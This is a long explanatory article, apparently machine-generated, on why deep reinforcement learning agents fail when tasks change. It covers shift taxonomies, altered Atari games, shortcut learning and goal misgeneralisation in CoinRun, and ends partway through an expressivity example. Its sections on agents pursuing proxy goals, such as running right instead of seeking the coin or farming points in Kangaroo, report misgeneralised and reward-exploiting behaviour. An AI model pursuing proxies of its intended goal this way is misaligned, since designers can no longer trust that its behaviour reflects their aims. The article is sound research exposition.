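# Why deep reinforcement learning policies fail when the task changes, and the proposed remedies

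## Policies, returns and changes of task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns using a neural network with many layers. Such agents reached human-level scores on a set of Atari video games in 2015 and have since mastered much harder tasks, but their skill is often narrow. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) found in *Schema Networks* that raising the paddle by a few pixels in Breakout was enough to disrupt the play of an agent trained on the standard version, though the change gives a human player no trouble. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how to fix it. To follow the disagreement, readers need terms for what an agent learns, what it means for a task to change, and when a test of transfer is fair.

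### The decision process

The standard description of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function that assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play, and the ball knocks out bricks at the top. The state is the position of the paddle, the position and velocity of the ball, and the bricks that remain. The agent often receives only an observation of the state, such as the image on the screen. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode.

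A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan, calls this sum the effective planning horizon, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the horizon in time. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds.

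Which policy is optimal depends partly on the discount factor, γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. The return from going right is 50γ − 50γ². This is close to zero when γ is near 0, because the 50 is heavily discounted, and when γ is near 1, because the −50 nearly cancels the 50. In between, it peaks at 12.5. An agent that maximises return goes right for intermediate values of γ and left for very small or very large ones, although the fork stays the same.

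A value function predicts the return from a state, under a given policy. When it takes both a state and an action as input, the usual letter for it is Q. A one-step model predicts something much more local, the next state and the next reward. For the best possible policy the two are related by Bellman's equation:

Q(s, a) = expected next reward + γ × expected value of [the highest Q available in the next state]

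An agent with an accurate one-step model can in principle compute Q by planning, which means using the model to trace the consequences of its actions. Model-free methods learn a value function or a policy directly from experience, without a model.

Three model-free algorithms recur in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) learns Q. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) describes how it draws past steps at random from a store of experience and moves the network's estimate for each one towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q in the next state, as estimated by an older copy of the network. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), runs many copies of the agent in parallel and learns both a policy and a value function. It makes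 an action more likely when the rewards of the next few steps, plus the value of the state they lead to, exceed the value function's prediction. This excess is an estimate of the action's advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also uses advantage estimates to learn a policy, and it learns only from experience that the current policy has collected.

### A family of tasks

Discussing transfer requires a collection of tasks with something in common. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a collection as a contextual Markov decision process, building on a definition from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021). The state consists of a context, which stays fixed within an episode but may differ between episodes, and a second part that changes as the agent acts. The context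 can determine the starting states, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent observes, so each value of the context defines one ordinary decision process. The context may be visible to the agent, like the layout of a maze on the screen, or hidden, like the friction of a floor.

Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, is the standard example. The context is the level generator's seed. In the usual test, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, then plays levels drawn from the generator's full range.

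Those test levels are new to the agent, but they come from the same generator as the training levels. A robot that trains in simulation and then has to work in a real kitchen faces an out-of-distribution task, because its training distribution doesn't produce real kitchens. Where the context consists of measurable quantities, Kirk and colleagues make finer distinctions. Suppose training on Breakout covers a range of ball speeds and a range of paddle widths. A speed and a width inside both ranges require interpolation, and a ball faster than any in training requires extrapolation. If the fast balls always came with wide paddles in training, a fast ball with a narrow paddle is a new combination of familiar values, which can still be hard.

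An agent trained on a single version of a game has a training distribution with one member, so every variation is out of distribution, however slight it looks to a person. Much of the evidence from Atari games comes from testing such agents on variations.

### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort changes by the part of the interaction in which they arise. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step (state s, observation o, action a, next state s′, reward r) as a product:

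p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A change of task may alter the rule that generates any of the five factors. Breakout has a variation for each factor, though the last one here is hypothetical.

- Starting states: Kansky and colleagues put a wall in the middle of the screen. The ball moves and the bricks break as before, but the agent has to aim around the wall.
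- Observations: one of the game's original modes, which Farebrother and colleagues used, hides the bricks until the ball hits them. The bricks are still there, and the screen no longer shows them.
- Dynamics: *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) lists modifications that pull the ball downwards or make it drift sideways. Changes like these are the business of *HackAtari* (2024), a tool that alters Atari games by rewriting the console's memory.
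- Rewards: in another version by Kansky and colleagues, six colours of brick pay +1 and two colours pay −1, where the standard game has no bricks that cost points.
- Policy implementation: someone could run a trained Breakout network at lower numerical precision, so that rounding alters some of its choices while the task stays the same.

Some changes are harder to classify than the list suggests. Kirk and colleagues treat colour changes, such as recolouring the bricks, as changes of observation, while Wibowo and colleagues treat colours and layouts that stay fixed from the start of an episode as part of the starting state. Robustness to "visual" change may therefore mean different things in different papers.

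Kansky and colleagues trained agents on a version of Breakout with good and bad bricks, marked by colour, in random positions. They then tested the agents with all the good bricks on one half of the wall and all the bad ones on the other. The reward rule differs from that of ordinary Breakout, but each colour kept its reward between training and test, so only the starting layout changed.

This taxonomy counts a change in the rule as a shift, but not a change in the data alone. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a constant rule are not a shift, even though the scene keeps changing. It is also not a shift when an agent reaches new states because it has improved.

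Robustness to one kind of change is a poor predictor of robustness to others. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published scores for PPO on a simulated running robot. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the observations cut the return from 5,751 to 901, while noise of the same size on the actions cut it to 3,790. They point out that equal amounts of noise may not be equally severe disturbances. They also tested five changes on a 30-by-30 grid, where agents kept learning after the change. DQN recovered better when stationary obstacles began to move than it did from any other change, but this change harmed PPO the most.

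The available tests also cover some kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. When researchers claim without qualification that a method "generalises", their evidence therefore probably comes from new layouts or new appearances.

### Zero-shot transfer and the generalisation gap

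Zero-shot transfer is performance on a changed task with no further training on it. In the formal version by Kirk and colleagues, the experimenter fixes a set of training contexts, a set of test contexts and an amount of training experience, and the score is the expected return on the test contexts. Transfer with further training is instead measured by how much the earlier learning speeds up the new learning. An agent can fail at zero-shot transfer and still learn the changed task faster, because a network that performs badly on that task may hold features worth reusing.

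Policies with memory are hard to classify because they can adjust their behaviour during an episode while their weights stay fixed. Kirk and colleagues allow such adjustment under zero-shot transfer, whereas Wibowo and colleagues class learning from the history of the interaction as adaptation.

The generalisation gap is the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks. It is useful but can mislead, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. The gap also loses its meaning if the test tasks are harder than the training tasks or use a different reward scale. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at test performance and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate two methods with similar test scores.

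Neither number is enough to tell whether the changed task was learnable at all. That requires a reference agent trained on it from scratch, which Farebrother and colleagues provided for each of their Atari variations. One variation of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, has faster traffic and sends the chicken back to the start after every collision. DQN trained on the default game averaged 0.1 on this variation, while DQN trained on the variation itself scored 0.0. On this evidence, DQN could not learn the variation even from scratch, so the score of 0.1 does not by itself show a failure of transfer.

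### When a test is fair

A test can also be unfair because no policy the agent could have learned would have worked. Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark should have at least one policy that is optimal on all of its training and test tasks. In image classification, a picture of a dog still shows a dog after someone brightens it, so some function classifies every picture correctly and the only problem is finding it. In reinforcement learning, a policy that is optimal on every task may not exist, because a change in the task can alter the best action without altering anything the agent sees.

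The main example of a violation is hidden gravity. In many simulated robot tasks, the observation consists of joint positions and velocities. If gravity varies between tasks, the same observation can occur under weak and strong gravity, but the best action differs. A policy that chooses an action from the current observation alone must therefore choose wrongly in at least one of the two cases.

A simple example shows how much a policy without memory can lose when it cannot tell which task it faces. Suppose a game has ten rounds. In each round a ball falls to one side of the paddle, the agent presses left or right once, and a catch earns one point. The buttons are reversed in half of the games, and nothing on the screen shows which. An agent that knew the version would score 10 every time. A policy without memory that presses towards the ball with probability q scores 10q on average in normal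 games and 10(1−q) in reversed ones. Its overall average is 5 whatever q is, so neither more training nor a more powerful network can improve such a policy.

Irpan and Song give two repairs. The first is to show the policy the context, here with a light that comes on when the buttons are reversed, which brings the score back to 10. The second is to let the policy use the history of the episode. A policy with memory can press towards the ball in the first round, observe which way the paddle moves, and choose the correct buttons in later rounds. It scores 10 in normal games and 9 in reversed ones. Strictly speaking, the principle still fails because the policy loses a point in reversed games, but the average loss has shrunk from half the points to a twentieth.

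Both repairs change the policy's input, which makes it hard to compare agents with different repairs. The principle is also only a minimum requirement. It ensures that a policy good at every task exists, but training may settle on another that does equally well on the training tasks and worse on the rest.

In most of the Breakout variations, the agent's input shows what has changed. The wall and the raised paddle are visible in a single image. The downward pull on the ball is not, but DQN usually receives the last four images together, which in principle show the bend in the ball's path. A change in reward may not be visible at all. If red bricks were worth +1 in one task and −1 in another that looked identical, no policy could be right about both from the start. Kirk and colleagues note that designers who vary the reward often also have to give the policy some indication of the goal. The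 test with good and bad bricks avoids this problem because the colours keep their meaning. The mode with hidden bricks is a doubtful case because four images are too few to show which bricks have gone. An agent with no longer memory therefore lacks information it would have in the ordinary game, which may account for part of any drop in its score.

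## What happens when a trained agent's task changes

Until about 2018, most researchers tested an agent on the same game it had trained on. An agent can score highly in such a test by mastering the game or by memorising it. Several groups then began to test agents on starting states, levels and rules that differed from those in training. Any explanation of poor transfer has to account for their results and for later ones from altered Atari games and mazes.

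### Early studies of overfitting

A simulator's random seed determines how an episode begins. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents on one to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 test seeds. In the Thrower task, a simulated arm throws a ball at a box whose position depends on the seed. The average return on the test seeds was about −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after 100 (closer to zero is better).

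They also tested for memorisation directly, by multiplying the reward in some regions of the state space by random numbers. Agents trained on one seed learned the scrambled reward, but agents trained on 100 seeds could not memorise that much and learned the true reward as long as enough of it was left unscrambled. When the network also had to predict the next state and reward, as a one-step model does, the generalisation gap grew in Thrower, and a gap appeared in an arm-reaching task where the model-free agent had none.

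Other studies that year found the same pattern in games with levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that policies trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than random play on others. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a sizeable gap between performance on training mazes and new ones, even after training on 20,000 randomly generated mazes.

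In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made much smaller changes. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could edit its state. In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid, scores for each line segment on the first visit, and avoids five enemies. The researchers trained a variant of DQN on the normal game and then filled in one segment before play began. Although this left the agent slightly less to do, its reward fell by a factor of about ten. It also did badly when they moved the player's starting position, and in both cases it mostly stood still.

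Witty and colleagues also trained reference agents on the altered games. These agents reached 77% of the normal score with segments filled in and 90% with random starting positions, so both versions were learnable and the original agent's collapse was a real failure of transfer. An agent trained with some enemies missing reached only 14% of the normal score, so a low score on that version is weak evidence of failed transfer. The original agent's value estimates were roughly right in the normal game and consistently too high in the altered ones. The most effective remedy they tried was to begin each training episode with 50 random actions, which nearly doubled the reward in the altered games.

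### Pong with a lazy opponent

When an agent does worse on a harder version of a game, the added difficulty may be the whole reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* therefore focuses on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. Because the games' source code is not public, the researchers make these changes with HackAtari, a tool that offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. They find the memory cell that holds, for example, an enemy's position and overwrite it while the game runs, which changes that one element and leaves the rest of the game alone.

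Pong is the clearest case. The height of the computer opponent's paddle closely follows the ball's. HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variation keeps that paddle still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, but doesn't change how the ball moves or how the agent's own paddle works. On a scale from −21 to 21, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. The agents had been using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was.

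Common inspection methods do not show that PPO agents in Pong depend on the opponent. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the image that most affect a network's output, highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer would naturally conclude that the agent follows the ball. Only a change to the game reveals its dependence on the opponent.

The opponent's position is a shortcut: a regularity that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. A simplified model shows why reward doesn't prevent this. Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose that the agent moves its own paddle to the height

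t = w·b + (1 − w)·e

where w is between 0 and 1. An agent with w = 1 follows the ball and an agent with w = 0 copies the opponent. If the opponent is always level with the ball, then e = b, and t = b whatever w is. All these policies catch every ball and earn the same return, so the reward cannot favour one of them over another. Once the opponent stands still, the agent misses the ball's height by (1 − w)·|e − b|, which is zero only for the policy that follows the ball.

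More training on the same game would not help in this model, because frames in which e equals b carry no information about w. The value of w that training reaches depends on the network and the learning algorithm, which make some rules easier to learn than others. In the real game, the opponent's paddle matches the ball closely but not perfectly, so the reward slightly favours following the ball, though evidently not enough for DQN and PPO to learn to do so.

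### Results across seventeen games

The same paper tested six deep reinforcement learning methods on 32 variations of 17 games. The methods were DQN, three of its relatives (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience with many copies of the agent at once. The agents trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames. The researchers also had people play 15 of the games and one variation of each. The table shows typical scores before and after some of the changes.

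| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
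| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

To compare changes across games, the paper subtracts a random policy's score from each score, then divides the change by the original value. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other methods lost more. Nine of the ten are clear collapses. The tenth is apparently Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90 on that variation, so the correction turns the rise into a drop.

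A relative measure also doesn't show how well the agents played originally. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, IMPALA's score fell by about 75% and people's rose by about 30%, but IMPALA still scored seven times as much as people did. Averaged over all the variations, it still scored higher than expert human players.

It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. The paper suggests that IMPALA's distributed data collection and smoother policy updates helped, and elsewhere points to its architecture. The paper's description of the experiments says IMPALA used a different network from all the other agents, but an appendix says PPO used an IMPALA-style network too. If the appendix is right, the network is unlikely to be the explanation.

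Some of the failures follow no obvious rule. HackAtari can stop the traffic in Freeway in two ways. With the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39, well above its normal 31, and IMPALA scored 11. With the cars stopped in other positions, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA 35. Both versions are trivial for anyone who knows that a stationary car is harmless. It is hard to think of one wrong rule that would explain both agents' scores. It seems more likely that each network's output in these unfamiliar scenes was partly an accident of training. A few changes helped. In Asterix, a different player character raised IMPALA's score from about 3,500 to 240,000, although random play also scores far higher in this version.

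### Agents that receive objects

If agents fail because they learn from raw images, giving them entities instead should help. Entities are objects, or parts of objects, with attributes such as position and colour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested several agents that were given entities, all trained with PPO. Some received an image that showed only where the objects were. SCoBots received a list of objects and their properties, and some SCoBots chose actions with a decision tree instead of a neural network.

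SCoBots lost the least performance overall, about 20%, and the decision-tree version lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-centric agents. In Boxing, PPO with a plain mask of the objects scored 96 before and after the player turned red, while PPO with the full image fell from 99 to −1. Masks also helped in Pong with the lazy opponent, where PPO scored 12 with them and −15 without.

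Most gameplay changes still lowered scores sharply. Every object-centric agent scored 0 in a version of Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts. In the changed Ms. Pac-Man maze, none scored above 548, though all had scored more than 3,600 in the original. A list of entities removes irrelevant colours and backgrounds, but it still includes the opponent's paddle in Pong, and symbolic agents had relied on that paddle too in earlier tests. The comparison between masks and full images is also imperfect, because the agents with masks trained for 40 million frames and the others for 200 million.

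### The comparison with people

For the human study, the researchers recruited people online who were not professional gamers. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The paper's main text gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. The appendix supports 128, because 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. A total of 128 works out to eight or nine people per game.

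Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man. In Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. In Pong, Space Invaders and several other games, the improvement is small compared with the differences between players.

The paper argues from this that the agents learned the wrong rules. It claims that a policy that had learned a game properly would do at least as well after a change that makes the game easier for people. Because the agents did worse, the paper concludes that they must have been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

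However, people had several advantages, so the study tested zero-shot transfer only in the agents. People read a description of the game first, and the study's sample screen, for Freeway, includes the information that all cars are stopped. They always played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents' weights were fixed and their input covered only the last four frames.

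A fairer procedure would remove these advantages but not the largest one, which is prior knowledge. The agents trained on 200 million frames, which is more than 900 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second. People reached their level in under half an hour, which was only possible because they already knew a great deal. They knew that a boxer in a red shirt boxes like any other and that a stopped car can't run anyone over. The agents couldn't have learned the first of these facts from their training, because the boxer was the same colour in every frame. An agent that finds its own boxer by colour has learned a rule that fits all its training data and is wrong only because the designers intended a different one.

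In Kangaroo, the aim is for a mother kangaroo to reach her joey, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys, and the agents put punching ahead of the rescue. PPO scored 13,525 points, more than four times the expert human score of 3,035, so its policy was excellent at earning the game's reward. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer but also removes the agents' source of points. The resulting score of 0 shows that the policy was narrow, but not that the agent was mistaken about how the original game awarded points.

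So the fact that people adapt is generally weak evidence that the agent learned the wrong rule. The evidence is much stronger for Pong, where the researchers suspected a specific shortcut, disabled it and little else, and got the collapse they predicted. The human scores do show that the altered games are playable, which researchers would otherwise have to check by training a reference agent from scratch. But they don't help much in choosing between explanations of the failure. People think about the consequences of each action, see objects, have met thousands of different tasks and notice when something is unfamiliar, so their success fits every explanation.

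### Lost competence and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons an agent may score nothing on an altered task. In a capability failure, the agent loses its competence. Langosco and colleagues' slides illustrate this with an agent that sees the game at a different contrast. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded, and that goal no longer earns reward on the altered task.

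Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. The levels are procedurally generated, so the agent cannot memorise them, but in training the coin is always at the far right. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the right-hand end of the level, and generally went past the coin. In training, going to the coin and going right had always earned the same reward.

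A randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it without seeking it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced their behaviour slightly.

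Agents reached the coin far more reliably in the test when it was placed randomly, instead of at the right-hand end, in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level found coins anywhere in the level. The original agents had failed because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, not because there were too few levels.

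An agent can learn to pursue something that is only imperfectly correlated with reward. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the agent uses up a key to open each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured in its inventory in the corner of the screen. One likely reason the agents pursued keys is that they came across keys more often than they opened chests, which made collecting keys easier to learn.

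The CoinRun agents also show that a policy and a value function can learn different substitutes for the same goal. The researchers gave the value function 950 images from various points in the levels, with and without a coin. It assigned high values near the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall at the end permeable, the predicted value was highest just before the wall, so a policy that followed the value function would have stopped there. The agent instead kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it. Correcting the value function alone might therefore not correct the policy.

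Calling "go right" a goal invites the objection that it may be a mere habit. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path τ through the environment. Under one, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function R. Under the other, it comes from a fixed policy d, which they call a device, with no goal behind it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·p(R), summed over possible reward functions

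p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·p(d), summed over possible devices

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward on the altered task but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than under the second. The researchers tested this on a small grid. For a policy that went to the goal's old location, the calculation gave a probability above 0.999 that it was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so nobody has applied it to CoinRun, where the evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes from watching what the agents do.

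The scores on the altered Atari games don't show whether the agents lost competence or pursued the wrong goal. The failure after the boxer turned red looks like lost competence. In Pong, the agent may still be trying to return the ball but be unable to locate it because it relied on a perceptual shortcut, in which case its goal would be unchanged. Only the failure in Kangaroo looks much like pursuit of a wrong goal, and there the agents had learned to do what the game's scoring rewarded.

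### Predicting the goal from the training history

The CoinRun researchers chose the misleading regularity themselves, so they knew what to look for. Predicting which goal an agent will pursue would be more useful. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each training maze contained a goal object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. Using PPO, they trained 12 agents on one goal each and another 96 on two goals in succession. They then placed each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The objects came in 24 types, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had met as a goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

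The agents remained competent, and their choices between two objects were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training had determined how they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half.

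The preferences depended on the whole training history, and not only on the last goal:

- Shape generally counted for more than colour, with the cross shape counting most and black least.
- Features of the first goal kept some of their attraction after training on the second.
- A feature that both goals shared became more attractive, and the new feature that came with it became less attractive than it would otherwise have been.

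Agents do not always favor shape over color. In one maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they went to the yellow gem 89% of the time.

Brown and Young's method for predicting the preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. Let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature that an object has and a 0 for the rest. The predicted value of the object is

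v = φ · S w

where the matrix S makes some features count more than others and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. If the object is the only one in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is e^v/(1 + e^v). The method then simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to make the goal more likely, until v approaches a ceiling, 1/τ (τ here is a constant that limits how reliably the simulated agent reaches its goal). A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced. If each stage runs to completion, the result is

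w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The goal's value is below the ceiling, and training closes the gap by raising the values of the goal's features.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the effects of training history. Suppose that all features count equally and don't affect one another, that every value starts at 0, and that the ceiling is 4. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already contributes 2, so the shortfall is 2, and red and diamond rise by 1 each. Red ends at 3, cross stays at 2, and diamond reaches 1, whereas training on the red diamond alone would have raised red and diamond to 2 each. In a maze with a blue cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that this agent will choose the cross in 73% of the episodes in which it reaches either, although it trained on the diamond most recently.

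To test the method, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. They fitted one set of 57 numbers to all the agents. The method predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried, including one that used only the last goal. When fitted to agents with one training goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the goals did almost as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect.

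These results come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with one training run for each combination of goals. The method also needs a list of features that an agent might come to value. The researchers could write this list because they had designed the objects in the mazes. For an Atari game, someone would first have to think of the features to include, such as the opponent's paddle.

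## The view that long-run return is the wrong thing to learn

One explanation for these failures is that training optimises policies for long-run return. Whether training reinforces an action depends on the return, which depends on everything the agent does afterwards. A change in one part of a task can therefore alter the best action in distant states where nothing looks different. A one-step model predicts only the next step, so its predictions go wrong only where the task itself has changed. On this view, an agent should learn the one-step model and work out long-run consequences by planning, which is how Kansky and colleagues designed Schema Networks.

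### A corridor with a moved reward

Suppose an agent moves left or right along a row of five cells, A to E, starting in B, C or D. The episode ends when it enters A or E. Entering E gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The task then changes so that entering A gives 1 and entering E gives 0.

| Cell | Left leads to | Right leads to | Best action, reward at E | Best action, reward at A |
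|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | C | right | left |
| C | B | D | right | left |
| D | C | E | right | left |

The Q-values follow from Bellman's equation. With the reward at E, moving right from D earns 1 immediately. Moving right from C earns no immediate reward but leads to D, where the highest Q is 1, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving left from C leads to B, where the highest Q is 0.81, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

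| Move | Next reward, reward at E | Next reward, reward at A | Q, reward at E | Q, reward at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, right | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C, left | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| C, right | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| D, left | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| D, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The transitions stay the same and only two of the six one-step rewards change, but four of the six Q-values change, and the best action reverses in all three cells. The other two Q-values stay the same because they belong to the moves into C, which is equally far from both ends. In a corridor with 101 inner cells, 200 of the 202 Q-values would change, while still only two of the rewards would.

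An agent that kept its old policy would walk to E every time and score nothing, which is worse than moving at random. An agent with a one-step model would have to correct two numbers and plan again. Q-values also depend on the agent's own later choices, even when the task stays the same. Moving left from C is worth 0.729 if the agent then turns round in B, but 0 if it always goes left from B.

The example leaves out some difficulties, such as how the agent with a model finds out that the reward has moved. If nothing on the screen shows this, its model still predicts a reward at E, so the agent plans a route to E, where the old policy would also go. In that case, one-step prediction reduces how much the agent must relearn but does not help with zero-shot transfer.

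Suppose instead that a visible coin marks the rewarded cell. The rule "entering the coin's cell gives a reward of 1" now holds in both versions, but the policy "move towards the coin" also works in both, as does a value function that depends only on the distance to the coin. Each kind of agent could learn a rule that transfers, but training may not find it. If the coin was always at E in training, a reward predictor could just as well learn that entering the rightmost cell gives the reward. Learning one-step rewards therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity that made policies fail in CoinRun.

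Other changes favour the policy. Suppose the reward stays at E but the floor becomes slippery, so that each move has a one in ten chance of leaving the agent where it was. The old model is now wrong everywhere because all six transitions have changed, but the old policy needs no correction because the best action in every cell is the same. How well a learned function transfers therefore depends on the change as well as on the function.

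Planning can be powerful when the model is right. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) notes that planning methods controlled simulated robots in near real time on 2012 hardware, with no training, and that standard tree search easily outscored DQN on Atari. Irpan adds that the comparison is unfair because the planners could consult the simulator itself. A learned model makes mistakes, and they accumulate over the steps of a plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 50 steps of a plan right only about 60% of the time.

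### How complicated values and policies can be

In the corridor, the value function is at least easy to write down. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task in which the one-step model is simple and the best policy is extremely complicated. The state s is a number from 0 up to 1, and there are two actions:

f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1

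f(s, 1) = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1

Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and H is the effective planning horizon, 1/(1−γ). Doubling s shifts its binary digits one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 at the H-th place. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, meaning s is at least ½, and loses a small amount of reward for using action 1. For each action, the graph of the next state against s has at most three straight pieces.

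Every digit eventually reaches the first place, where only a 1 earns a reward, so the agent should turn 0s into 1s while it can. If we ignore carries, its action affects only the H-th digit of the next state, which was digit H+1 of the current state. The agent should take action 1 to flip that digit if it is 0, and leave it unchanged if it is already 1. With H = 4, for example, the state 0.01100 has a 0 in fifth place. Action 0 leads to 0.1100 and action 1 leads to 0.1101, whose final 1 reaches the first place three steps later.

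The best policy therefore depends only on digit H+1, but that digit switches between 0 and 1 every time s grows by 2^(−(H+1)). As a function of s, the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 for γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99.

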